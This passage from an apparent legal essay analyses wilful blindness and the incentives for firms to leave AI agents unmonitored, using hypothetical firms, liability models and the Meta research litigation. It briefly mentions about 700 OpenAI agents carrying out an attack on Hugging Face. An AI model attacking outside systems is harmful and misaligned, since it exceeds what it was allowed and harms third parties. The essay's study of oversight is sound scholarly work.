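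Unlike the doctor at the bedside, who suspects nothing, the director keeps the agent running every day knowing that it has already demanded money from people who had paid. He doesn't know which debtors it is cheating now, but he knows of the risk, so he deserves blame for continuing as well as for the order. Smith's puzzle would apply better to a manager who switched off the logs of an agent with no known faults, heard no complaints and forgot about it.

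### Whether not knowing is as bad as knowing

The majority in *Jewell* assumed that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender examined this assumption in a 1994 article, *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*. They argued that even if a wilfully ignorant defendant is as blameworthy as a knowing one, a court should not convict him under a statute that requires knowledge, because courts may punish only what the law has prohibited. Justice Kennedy based his dissents on much the same concern.

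We can test the moral claim by imagining a second director who reads every transcript, sees the wrongful demands and leaves the agent running. Both directors cause the same losses and make the same profit. It would be odd if the first deserved much more lenient treatment merely because he had arranged not to read the transcripts.

But the second director has shown that he will knowingly cheat people, and the first may not be willing to. Kirfel and her co-authors note that legal theorists and philosophers consider the ignorant person equally to blame only if he would have acted the same way had he known.

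The dictator experiments suggest that many people who avoid information would have acted differently if they had it. In the original experiment, 26 percent of dictators chose selfishly when they knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, compared with 63 percent when they could avoid finding out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the selfish choices in the second group came from people who would have chosen fairly if they had known about the conflict. The same calculation on the pooled results gives about a quarter. Some of these people may have been inattentive rather than wilfully ignorant, but the figures make it hard to argue that everyone who avoids information would have acted the same way with it.

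The operations director does badly on this test. When he learned of two wrongful demands, he replied that recoveries were up by a third. That is fairly good evidence of what he would have done about the rest. A manager who had refunded the first two debtors and only later lost interest in the logs would have a better claim to being less culpable than someone who knew.

The following case is an argument against giving this condition so much weight. Suppose a manager avoids the logs because he expects that reading them would make him feel obliged to switch the agent off. He would not have kept it running knowingly, but he understands what the logs probably contain and avoids them so that his conscience won't interfere with the profits. It seems wrong to judge him less harshly because he would have stopped if he had read them.

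### How serious the failure was

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a narrower version of the equal culpability claim in his 2014 article *Willful Ignorance, Culpability, and the Criminal Law*. He argues that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only when failing to find out was a sufficiently serious breach of a duty to do so. This avoids blaming everyone who chooses not to check as if they knew, such as FedEx when it carries a sealed parcel, or a man who puts his mother's suitcase in the car without opening it.

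A clinic manager might switch off an agent's logs because they contain patients' medical details. She has the agent tested every week with invented patients and reads every complaint. She doesn't know what the agent said to any particular patient, and in that respect she is as ignorant as the operations director. But she has a good reason for not keeping the logs and has found another way to detect mistakes, so her failure to inform herself is slight, if it is a failure at all. The director, by contrast, had a specific warning, an easy way to follow it up and no replacement for the transcripts, and other people were losing money.

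Sarch's version gives the more sensible answer in both cases. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how much a deployer ought to find out. Banks have detailed rules on this, but most firms that run AI agents do not. If a manager skips half the checks an expert would recommend, people who agree with Sarch could still disagree about whether that failure is serious enough to make him as culpable as someone who knew.

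### Foxes and ostriches

David Luban, a philosopher of law, puts more weight on motive. In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), he contrasts the fox, who stays ignorant to have a defence later, with the ostrich, who stays ignorant because the truth would be unpleasant. The fox has already decided to go ahead and is preparing for an investigation. Luban considers him at least as culpable as someone who acts with full knowledge. He is more lenient towards the ostrich, who might have stopped if he had been made to face the facts. Luban's ostrich is a weaker character than Posner's in *Giovannetti*, who buries his head on purpose.

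A manager's handling of the logs can help distinguish an ostrich from a fox. An ostrich needs only to stop reading them, and can leave them on the server, where an auditor, a regulator or a debtor's lawyer might one day find them. The operations director's order also kept the evidence from everyone else, which looks more like the behaviour of a fox. He could reply that storage costs money and that recordings of debtors create privacy risks. A court would want to know whether he had mentioned either concern before the supervisor came to see him.

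Managers will often have mixed motives. One may dislike reading complaints and also see that having few records would help in court, and he may never have asked himself which was his reason. In a company, different people can also have different motives. A lawyer might design a policy of keeping few records with future lawsuits in mind, and hundreds of employees might follow it because it spares them unpleasant reading. By Luban's distinction, most of the blame would fall on the lawyer and on any executive who understood the policy's purpose, even though the employees were closer to the harm.

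## How liability can discourage monitoring

A lawyer who expects lawsuits may advise a company to produce less evidence about itself. Former employees and the District of Columbia accuse Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of following such advice when its researchers studied harm to young users. The dispute is about product research rather than AI agents, but it shows in unusual detail how knowledge can become a legal risk. Economists have worked out when a company facing this risk is better off not investigating, and which changes to the penalties would change its decision.

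### Studies that Meta stopped or narrowed

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality research. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, wrote that researchers studying sensitive subjects had to get an assigned lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. In one of his studies, 44 percent of headset users reported harm, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances, in the previous three weeks. Afterwards, he says, Meta removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

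*Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) describes similar control over Savage's research on children's safety. She wrote that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing, and that it began using her work so that it "could claim deniability". Her account suggests a legal motive. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts how companies collect data from children under 13, but it covers services not aimed at children only when the company actually knows that a user is a child. Savage says that Meta would have had to remove the children if it had acknowledged them, so it purposely avoided gathering the data. In 2023, Meta said it had no record of large numbers of underage users.

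The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports similar allegations from other current and former employees, who said that Meta had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto safety research. Sattizahn and Savage agree about the lawyers' role, but they testified together and are both severe critics of the company, so their accounts are not fully independent. Meta had already denied the general charge in 2021, when a senior executive said that it did not commission research and then brush it under the carpet if it disliked the results.

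In Project Mercury, the best-known study, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work, though the allegation, as reported by Carrier Management (2025), does not involve lawyers.

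Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). A spokesman quoted by LegalReader said the study was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that they could not. This objection is scientifically reasonable, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But a flawed pilot is also a reason to design a better study, and the districts complain that Meta did not design one.

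### The lawyers' advice

Four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023 provide more direct evidence of legal advice. Meta gave them to the District of Columbia, which was suing it under consumer protection law, and then demanded them back because they recorded confidential advice from its lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the demand in October 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. In another, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

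Legal privilege does not protect advice that a client used to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used advice this way, by seeking and following advice to obscure its liability while it already faced lawsuits. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

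Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and let Meta keep the advice confidential. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) describes the federal decision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, gives the fullest account of both. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions of the research that predated the advice still existed. The state court held that a company may keep advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" confidential, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

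The disagreement remains. In July 2026, the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order (Mealey's, *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception*, 2026), but it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). In the federal litigation, state attorneys general tried again to obtain communications with Meta's lawyers and lost. The magistrate judge did order Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

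The California rule protects ordinary legal advice, which companies need, but it also favours a company that never does the research. If the company runs a study, its opponents can usually obtain the results. If its lawyers advise against the study and it agrees, there are no results and the advice stays confidential. Opponents can still tell a jury what the company chose to study, but they cannot use its conversation with its lawyers, which is the best evidence of deliberate avoidance because it would reveal whether the company was saving money or avoiding bad news.

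### The research in court

Much of Meta's research survived, and jurors saw some of it in 2026. The New Mexico trial covered many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety, according to CBS News. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The penalties, at $5,000 per violation, came to $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice, which brought the case. The same week, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health. Her lawyers showed jurors documents in which Meta's executives described trying to attract children and teenagers and keep them on its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

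In May, a judge heard the second phase of New Mexico's case without a jury (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). In August the judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Chabba, *US*, 2026). Later that month a group of states put Meta on trial in Oakland, California, where their lawyer told jurors that "Meta knew a lot about kids' brains" (Fortune, 2026). About a week after the trial began, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion over ten years, though about 30 percent of the money depends on what its rivals do (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Thousands of other suits remained in late October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

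Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects AI companies' records of internal warnings and testing to shape verdicts in the same way, and thinks firms that use AI could be sued too. The $42 billion overstates the cost of the youth cases because it includes a $25 billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal that penalty.

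The CNBC report *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, quoted by Currier (2026), concluded that "the researchers' work can become a liability". That seems right, but nobody can say how much the research contributed to the verdicts, since jurors also heard from executives, engineers and former employees. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, is quoted in the same report and thought the findings seemed to contradict the company's public image. A company that published such findings, or fixed the problems, would be less exposed to a claim of deception. But a cautious lawyer could also conclude that it is simpler not to conduct such studies, so that they cannot be used as evidence in court.

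### When ignorance is cheaper

Economists described this incentive long before the Meta trials. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Steven Shavell examined when the threat of liability leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Under strict liability, a firm that pays for all the harm it causes has the right incentive to learn about its risks. If information would prevent $1 million of harm, the firm will buy it whenever it costs less than $1 million.

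Under negligence, whether liability discourages monitoring depends on how a court judges the firm's care. If the court considers only whether the firm took sensible precautions given what it knew, the firm can lower the standard it must meet by knowing less. The firm gains nothing from ignorance if the court also considers whether it should have found out more.

Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) considers what happens when a firm often escapes liability. A company that monitors its employees deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence that the government can use to convict the company of the rest. If the added risk of conviction outweighs the benefit of deterrence, a company liable for all its employees' crimes will monitor less, and raising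 the fine can reduce monitoring further.

In Arlen's model, employees commit fewer crimes because they fear that the company will catch them. An AI agent may not respond to that threat, but a deployer that reads the agent's logs can correct its instructions or data, so monitoring still both reduces harm and produces evidence.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm's agent has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a serious incident, such as charging thousands of people for debts they have already paid. If an incident occurs and the firm was not monitoring the agent, an opponent has a 25 percent chance of proving what happened. Monitoring costs $100,000 a year and halves the chance of an incident, but raises the chance of proof to 75 percent. The penalty for a proven incident is $10 million, and each incident does $4 million of harm, whether or not it is proven.

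| Yearly figure | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of proving an incident | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Expected penalty | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Firm's total expected cost** | **$500,000** | **$850,000** |
| Expected harm to other people | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| **Harm plus cost of monitoring** | **$800,000** | **$500,000** |

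The expected penalty is the chance of an incident, times the chance of proof, times $10 million. It is an average over many years, most of which pass without a penalty. The firm saves $350,000 a year on average by not monitoring. For society, monitoring prevents $400,000 of harm and costs $100,000, a net gain of $300,000. The penalty is not a social cost because it only moves money from the firm to someone else.

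Monitoring halves the chance of an incident but triples the chance of proof, so the chance of paying a penalty rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. A larger penalty therefore makes monitoring less attractive. With a $20 million penalty, the firm would expect to pay $1 million without monitoring and $1.6 million with it, and the difference would grow from $350,000 to $600,000.

The problem disappears if proof is certain. A firm that paid $4 million for every incident would expect to lose $800,000 without monitoring and $500,000 with it, so it would monitor, as Shavell's analysis predicts.

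### Changing the penalties

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Reinier Kraakman compared several remedies and distinguished preventing misconduct from detecting it. For an AI agent, limiting how much it can charge is prevention, while reading its transcripts is detection. Strict liability encourages the firm to set the limit, because that reduces incidents without creating evidence, but it can discourage the firm from reading the transcripts. Broadly, Arlen and Kraakman favoured keeping companies liable for misconduct while imposing much lower penalties on those that monitor, report what they find and cooperate.

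A separate penalty for failing to monitor could close the gap in the example if it added at least $350,000 to the firm's expected cost. If a regulator would discover the failure in only one year out of five, the fine would have to be at least $1.75 million. It should be easier to prove that logs are missing than to prove what the agent did, as the SEC found when brokers failed to keep their employees' messages.

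A discount for firms that monitor and report could have the same effect. The penalty would have to fall by about 47 percent, from $10 million to about $5.3 million. The firm would then expect to pay $400,000 in penalties and $100,000 for monitoring, the same total as if it did not monitor. Even with this discount, the firm would on average pay for the harm that the monitored agent still causes, because that expected harm is also $400,000.

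The 47 percent figure holds only if the chance of proof stays at 75 percent even when the firm reports incidents. If reporting made proof certain, the penalty would have to fall to $4 million, a cut of 60 percent. A legislature could also combine the two remedies. If the expected penalty for not monitoring were $150,000, a discount of about 27 percent would be enough. Some laws already reward firms for testing their AI systems.

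Another possibility is to bar opponents from using a firm's monitoring records against it. The chance of proof would stay at 25 percent, the monitoring firm's expected cost would fall to $350,000, and it would choose to monitor. But injured people would bear the cost, because they could not use the evidence they needed from the firm's records. Lawyers offer New York employers a partial version of this protection when they review hiring audits under legal privilege.

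Monitoring is not always worth encouraging. In the example, ten years of monitoring costs $1 million and prevents one incident on average. If an incident does less than $1 million of harm, a rule that makes the firm monitor wastes money.

### What the example leaves out

The penalty in the example is the same whether or not the firm knew about the incident. In practice, a firm that reads about wrongful charges and does nothing may face a much larger penalty than one that was only careless, so a firm that does not intend to fix problems has another reason not to monitor its agent. Monitoring may give a firm that does intend to fix them a defence, such as the one for debt collectors who can show that they had procedures for avoiding errors. Logs can also clear a firm when a customer complains about something the agent did not do.

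The example also leaves out the legal risk of not monitoring. Rite Aid's failure to measure its error rate became part of the FTC's case, and a jury that learns a manager switched off an agent's logs may infer that he knew what they contained. These risks make monitoring more attractive than it appears in the table, but only if an opponent finds out about the decision not to monitor.

Individual managers make these decisions, and their incentives can differ from the firm's. The firm pays for monitoring out of this year's budget, but Olson notes that large legal penalties take years to arrive. By then the manager who saved the $100,000 may have left. Even a well-designed discount may not influence him unless his own pay or job depends on it. Firms can also buy a monitoring tool to get the discount and then ignore its alerts, so someone has to check whether they are really monitoring.

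The result depends most on how much outsiders can prove without the firm's help. If they could prove 43 percent of incidents from their own records instead of 25 percent, the firm in the example would do slightly better by monitoring. Hugging Face could probably have traced its break-in to OpenAI even if OpenAI had kept no logs. But a job applicant rejected by an agent may never learn that software was involved, and a debtor who pays twice may not notice. Firms whose agents deal with people like these have the most to gain from not monitoring.

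## How existing law would treat four firms running AI agents

A firm that leaves its agent unmonitored to avoid creating evidence takes a legal risk, the size of which depends on which law its opponents can use. No American court appears to have decided whether such a firm was wilfully blind to what its agent did. The best guide is how courts and regulators have treated couriers, companies and boards that failed to look into other matters.

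### The cases compared

| Case | Prior duty to look? | Specific warning? | Deliberate avoidance? | Fault required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewell, the courier | No | Yes: an odd offer and an empty space in the trunk | Yes, according to the jury | Knowledge | Convicted |
| Pentalpha, the fryer maker | No | No, but it had copied a rival's product | Yes: it hid the copying from its lawyer | Knowledge | Liable |
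| Janis, the landlord | No | Weak | No | Knowledge | New trial |
| eBay | No | Only about reported listings, which it removed | No | Knowledge, or reason to know, of particular listings | Not liable |
| TD Bank, programme charge | Yes | Yes | Arguable, but irrelevant | Wilful failure to keep an adequate programme | Pleaded guilty |
| Brokers' unrecorded messages | Yes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | None | Fined |
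| Blue Bell's directors | Yes, a weak one | It reached managers but not the board | Irrelevant | Bad faith | Suit went ahead |
| Rite Aid | No specific duty | Yes | Irrelevant | None, if the practice was unfair | Settled |

Nobody had to prove that a company had avoided looking if the law already required it to look. In cases where there was no such duty and liability required knowledge, the defendants who lost had strong private reasons for suspicion, and the court could identify a moment when each chose not to investigate.

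A failed prosecution of FedEx suggests that a warning may have to be precise. In 2014 prosecutors charged the company with drug crimes for shipping parcels for illegal online pharmacies, and alleged that federal agencies and Congress had warned it several times. Just Security recounts that the judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. The government dropped the charges four days into the trial without giving a reason, so the case sets no precedent. UPS had already paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

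### Four firms

Suppose four firms each use an AI agent for about 50,000 tasks a year. Each agent can charge a customer's card and sometimes takes money the customer doesn't owe.

A furniture shop uses its agent to handle deliveries and returns. The vendor's software came with logging switched off, and nobody at the shop has ever thought about monitoring.

At the collection firm, the operations director heard about two wrongful demands and told the vendor to stop saving transcripts. Suppose several debtors had also complained by then.

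A hotel group bought a monitoring tool that sends an email whenever a charge looks wrong. The emails go to a shared mailbox that nobody reads.

A clinic deletes its agent's transcripts after 14 days because they contain medical details. Before deleting them, staff check a random sample of 300 each month. They also investigate every complaint and keep the related records.

| Claim | Furniture shop | Collection firm | Hotel group | Clinic |
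|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime requiring knowledge | No | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| Recklessness | Unlikely | Likely | Depends on what managers knew | No |
| Negligence | Likely if errors are common | Very likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Punitive damages | No | Likely | Possible | No |
| Consumer-protection law | Possible | Very likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Oversight claim | Weak | Strongest against the director himself | Weak | Very weak |

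These are predictions about American law, and the least certain is whether the collection firm has committed a crime that requires knowledge.

### The agent's act and the firm's state of mind

Most liability requires an injurious act and a culpable state of mind, and the law recognises neither in an algorithm because an algorithm is not a person. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) proposes treating an algorithm's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Companies are liable for their employees' conduct for the same two reasons. All four firms would meet the proposed test.

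A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in a civil case. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. According to Just Security, the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

If the agent's act is the firm's own, the firm is like the hotel group, which charged its guests itself. Unlike FedEx and the internet provider Cox, the firm cannot say that somebody else committed the wrong.

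The state of mind is harder to establish. In earlier work, Diamantis suggested inferring it from patterns of injurious conduct by people or algorithms. Under current law, a prosecutor would normally have to show that someone at the firm knew, or was wilfully blind to the fact, that it was taking money from people who owed nothing. Nobody at the shop suspected this, and the clinic's staff check for it. At the hotel group, somebody probably suspected that the agent made mistakes, but letting emails pile up looks more like Janis's lack of curiosity than an effort to stay ignorant.

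At the collection firm, the order to stop saving transcripts was a deliberate action even by Judge Posner's demanding standard. The director's best defence is that he never believed it highly probable that any particular debtor had already paid.

### One wrongful charge in 10,000

If an agent wrongly charges one customer in 10,000 and its errors are independent, each run has a 0.9999 chance of being free of errors. The chance that all 50,000 runs are free of errors is 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.7 percent. The firm can therefore be 99.3 percent sure that it has wrongly charged at least one customer, and it should expect about five such cases, even though the chance for any given customer is only 0.01 percent.

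If it is enough to suspect that some customer was wrongly charged, a firm becomes guiltier just by running its agent more often. After about 6,900 runs, it is more likely than not that at least one customer has been wrongly charged, even though the firm treats each customer no worse than a firm that has run the same agent 100 times. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this kind of awareness "statistical knowledge" and argues that it is generally much less culpable than knowing that a particular person will be harmed. A construction company can be nearly certain that someone will die on one of its sites over the next 20 years, but few people would say that it knowingly kills.

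If knowledge instead requires the firm to suspect that it wrongly charged a particular customer, the firm can wrongly charge thousands of people without legally knowing it, as long as it doesn't find out who they are. Copyright law has largely accepted this result. A statute protects websites from damages for what their users upload, but a site can lose that protection if it knows about infringing material and leaves it up. According to Fordham IPLJ's *With YouTube in Its Cites* (2012), surveys suggested that YouTube was generally aware of a significant number of infringing videos. But the Second Circuit held that only knowledge of specific instances counted, because a site could not otherwise comply with its duty to take the material down.

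The media company Viacom had also argued that YouTube was wilfully blind because it did not filter uploads. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, explains that the courts rejected this argument because the statute does not require monitoring, although the Second Circuit accepted that wilful blindness could prove knowledge of specific clips. When the case returned to the trial court in 2013, the judge found no wilful blindness. According to midpage's summary, *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*, the evidence showed how many clips there were but not that YouTube knew of particular ones.

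The reason for requiring specific knowledge is weaker for AI agents. YouTube could not remove a clip it had not identified, but a firm can correct its agent's instructions, or switch the agent off, without knowing which customers the agent has overcharged.

The calculation also depends on the errors being independent, which they often are not. Every run uses the same model, instructions and data, so one fault can affect them all. Suppose a software update has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, and a faulty update makes the agent overcharge one customer in 100. The average error rate is again one in 10,000, but the chance that the firm has overcharged anybody is now about 1 percent, not 99.3 percent, because the update is probably fine. A firm therefore needs more than an average error rate to work out what it should suspect.

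A customer's risk also depends on which group he is counted in. Johnson's *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* notes that courts routinely make the lawfulness of conduct depend on the objective probability of harm, while the conventional wisdom among criminal law theorists is that no such probability exists. Suppose payments take two days to appear in the agent's records, and one call in 5,000 reaches someone who paid within that time. If the agent wrongly charges half of these people, its overall error rate is still one in 10,000. But a manager who knows about the delay should expect the agent to overcharge half of the customers who have just paid.

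In a case like this, the most useful fact to ask about is whether the agent has a fault that affects a recognisable group of people. This is specific enough that a firm does not become guilty just by growing, and a firm can suspect such a fault without knowing any victim's name.

The operations director had heard about such a fault. Two wrongful demands in a dozen is 17 percent, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. Any single demand was therefore more likely to be right than wrong, but even at 2 percent the agent would make about 1,000 wrongful demands in 50,000 calls. So the director had good reason to be nearly certain that the agent was still demanding paid debts.

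A prosecutor would do best to charge him with an offence that covers a practice, such as fraud, which requires a dishonest scheme but not specific known victims. The government would still have to prove that he intended to defraud. An English court might find blind-eye knowledge more easily, because a suspicion that this agent is collecting debts that were already paid is much more targeted than the vague unease alleged against HSBC.

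### Measuring what a firm could have known

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably it could find the fact out. Each available check gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + time taken / reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The reference time is whatever length of time seems reasonable in the context. A check that takes a tenth of the reference time has a speed factor of 1 divided by 1.1, or about 0.91. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, its score is 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A check that takes as long as the reference time cannot score more than 0.5, even if it is always right.

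The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available check, and Perrier would treat the company as knowing the fact if the score passes a threshold, which he set at 0.7 in his simulations. A company that ran a good check would have actual knowledge, and one that could have run it but didn't would have constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known. A company would be wilfully blind if it was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately declined to run a check that would take almost no effort and give a nearly certain answer. In one of Perrier's examples, a manager at a financial firm tells staff not to run new searches for sanctions evasion until the next audit, although a search would take seconds.

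The scores depend heavily on the reference time. In Perrier's simulation, which he calls a toy, an imaginary company searched 62 documents by keyword. On two of four tasks, it found the right documents without error in about six seconds but scored only 0.62 and 0.63, too low to count as knowing what it had just found under Perrier's threshold. These scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. With a reference time of an hour, both would have been almost 1. A court would have to choose the reference time and the threshold, with little basis for either.

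The error rate can also be misleading when a tool is looking for something rare. Suppose the hotel group's tool flags 5 percent of correct charges and misses 5 percent of wrongful ones. If 5 of 50,000 charges are wrongful, the tool will send about 2,500 false alerts and probably four or five true ones. It could still score 0.86, but only about one alert in 500 would be right. Anyone reading an alert would have good reason to think the charge was correct.

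A firm's failure to run a cheap check is therefore only modest evidence that it was deliberately avoiding knowledge. Cost is an implausible excuse, but the failure does not show that anyone suspected a problem or thought of the check. The furniture shop could have read 20 transcripts in an hour if it had switched logging on, but nobody thought to do so. There are also far more cheap checks than any firm could run. The evidence is much stronger if somebody proposed the check and a manager refused, which is roughly what happened at the collection firm.

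A court that used Perrier's measure would have to calculate the collection firm's score as it stood just before the order. Once the vendor had stopped saving transcripts, no quick check of them was possible, so a later calculation would produce a lower score and the order itself would improve the firm's position.

### Information in the agent's own records

The collection firm's AI agent might look up an account, find a balance of zero and demand payment anyway. If a human collector did this, the law would usually treat the firm as knowing what the collector saw. American agency law does not extend that rule to software. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. For now, the zero balance is better evidence that the firm should have known nothing was owed than that it did know.

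*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests two other kinds of evidence that harm was foreseeable: an AI system's own estimates of risk and the knowledge in its training data. The estimates seem more useful, because courts already use manufacturers' internal risk assessments this way, and an agent that wrote "this debt may already be paid" before charging the card has produced something similar. Training data does little to distinguish one firm from another. A large model has processed text about almost every way of breaking the law, so every firm using it would be treated as having the same knowledge, whether or not anyone had warned them.

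If courts treated an agent's information as its deployer's knowledge, they would seldom need the doctrine of wilful blindness. They could find that OpenAI had known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because about 700 of its agents were carrying it out. A firm that switched off its logs would still count as knowing what its agents knew, even though the proof would be gone. This rule would be harsh in criminal cases, because courts would convict firms over records that nobody had time to read. It makes more sense in negligence, where a court can ask whether a careful firm would have read the records.

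### Recklessness and unread alerts

The director's uncertainty about individual debts would be a weak defense against a charge of recklessness, because he had seen the risk and higher recoveries do not justify taking money from people who have already paid. Just Security predicts that criminal charges against AI developers will require specific, credible and repeated warnings and a refusal to use feasible safeguards. The debtors' complaints matter under that standard because they show that the supervisor's report was not an isolated warning.

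The furniture shop was unaware of any risk, so it was not reckless under the Model Penal Code. Some civil laws define recklessness more broadly. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a credit reporting case, the Supreme Court included risks "so obvious" that the defendant should have known about them. Giving an agent access to customers' cards without any check might be reckless by that standard, though occasional wrong charges are a familiar mistake that customers report and shops refund.

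At the hotel group, it matters who knew that nobody was reading the mailbox. If head office and reception each thought the other was reading it, the group was careless. A manager who saw 2,000 unread alerts and left the agent running knew that the group had no working check. He could reply that most of the alerts were false, but this would be more convincing if he had opened a few dozen to check.

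Telling one clerk to read every alert might not help much. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes how people who supervise a mostly reliable system become less able to notice its errors and trust it even when they have reason not to. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a robot that had malfunctioned earlier towards a blocked exit. Htin warns that the law then tends to blame the person watching the system rather than those who designed the task. The hotel group should rank the alerts and have someone examine the most serious ones, since a person who reads 500 emails to find one error will probably miss it.

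### Negligence and punitive damages

A firm is liable for negligence only if it owed the injured person a duty of care. Herbosch explains in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that this duty depends on the deployer's relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient, and not on the use of AI. American courts also often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. A customer who was only overcharged may do better to sue for breach of contract or demand the money back, neither of which requires proof of carelessness. Negligence would matter more if the clinic's agent gave a patient dangerous advice.

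Herbosch notes that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Wrong charges are an obvious risk of letting software charge cards, so where a duty exists, the firms cannot defend themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted which customer the agent would harm.

Courts often decide what care was reasonable by using a formula named after Judge Learned Hand. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a wrongful charge does $400 of harm, and checking 300 runs takes 25 hours and costs $1,000.

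| | One error in 10,000 | One error in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful charges a year | 5 | 500 |
| Harm a year | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance that a sample of 300 contains an error | 3% | 95% |

The sample is a waste of money if errors are as rare as one in 10,000 runs, but leaving it out is plainly negligent if they are as common as one in 100. The furniture shop does not know its agent's error rate, so it has good reason to take at least one sample before leaving the agent alone. The clinic samples 3,600 runs a year. That would very probably reveal an error rate of one in 1,000, but has only about a 30 percent chance of catching an error as rare as one in 10,000, so the clinic also needs to investigate complaints.

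Htin objects that the formula fails when people cannot check an AI system's output, for example when the system finds patterns in a scan that doctors cannot see. This is a serious problem for some medical tools, but a clerk can easily compare a charge with an invoice.

A plaintiff must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm, which is harder without logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats the full log of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions as the main evidence in such cases. In one of its examples, an agent arranging its user's participation at Davos commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The log would help show whether the user had approved this and whether anyone had set a spending limit. The collection firm's debtors can prove from their bank statements that they paid twice, but not why the agent charged them again.

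Punitive damages require more than carelessness in most states. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. If the defendant is a company, the person at fault must be an officer, a director or a managing agent, meaning someone with real authority over company policy. The operations director probably qualifies, and a jury would not need to decide which debts he thought were false. A hotel receptionist who ignored the alerts would not qualify. English courts rarely award punitive damages, but one accepted ground is that the defendant expected to profit from a wrong by more than he would have to pay in compensation.

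### Consumer-protection law

Consumer-protection law poses a greater risk to all four firms than criminal law, because a regulator often does not have to prove knowledge. The FTC could argue that the hotel group charged thousands of cards without taking reasonable steps to catch errors, much as it argued against Rite Aid. The collection firm is in a worse position, because without transcripts it can hardly use the defence available to debt collectors who had procedures to avoid errors. The clinic faces little risk because it finds and refunds most of its errors.

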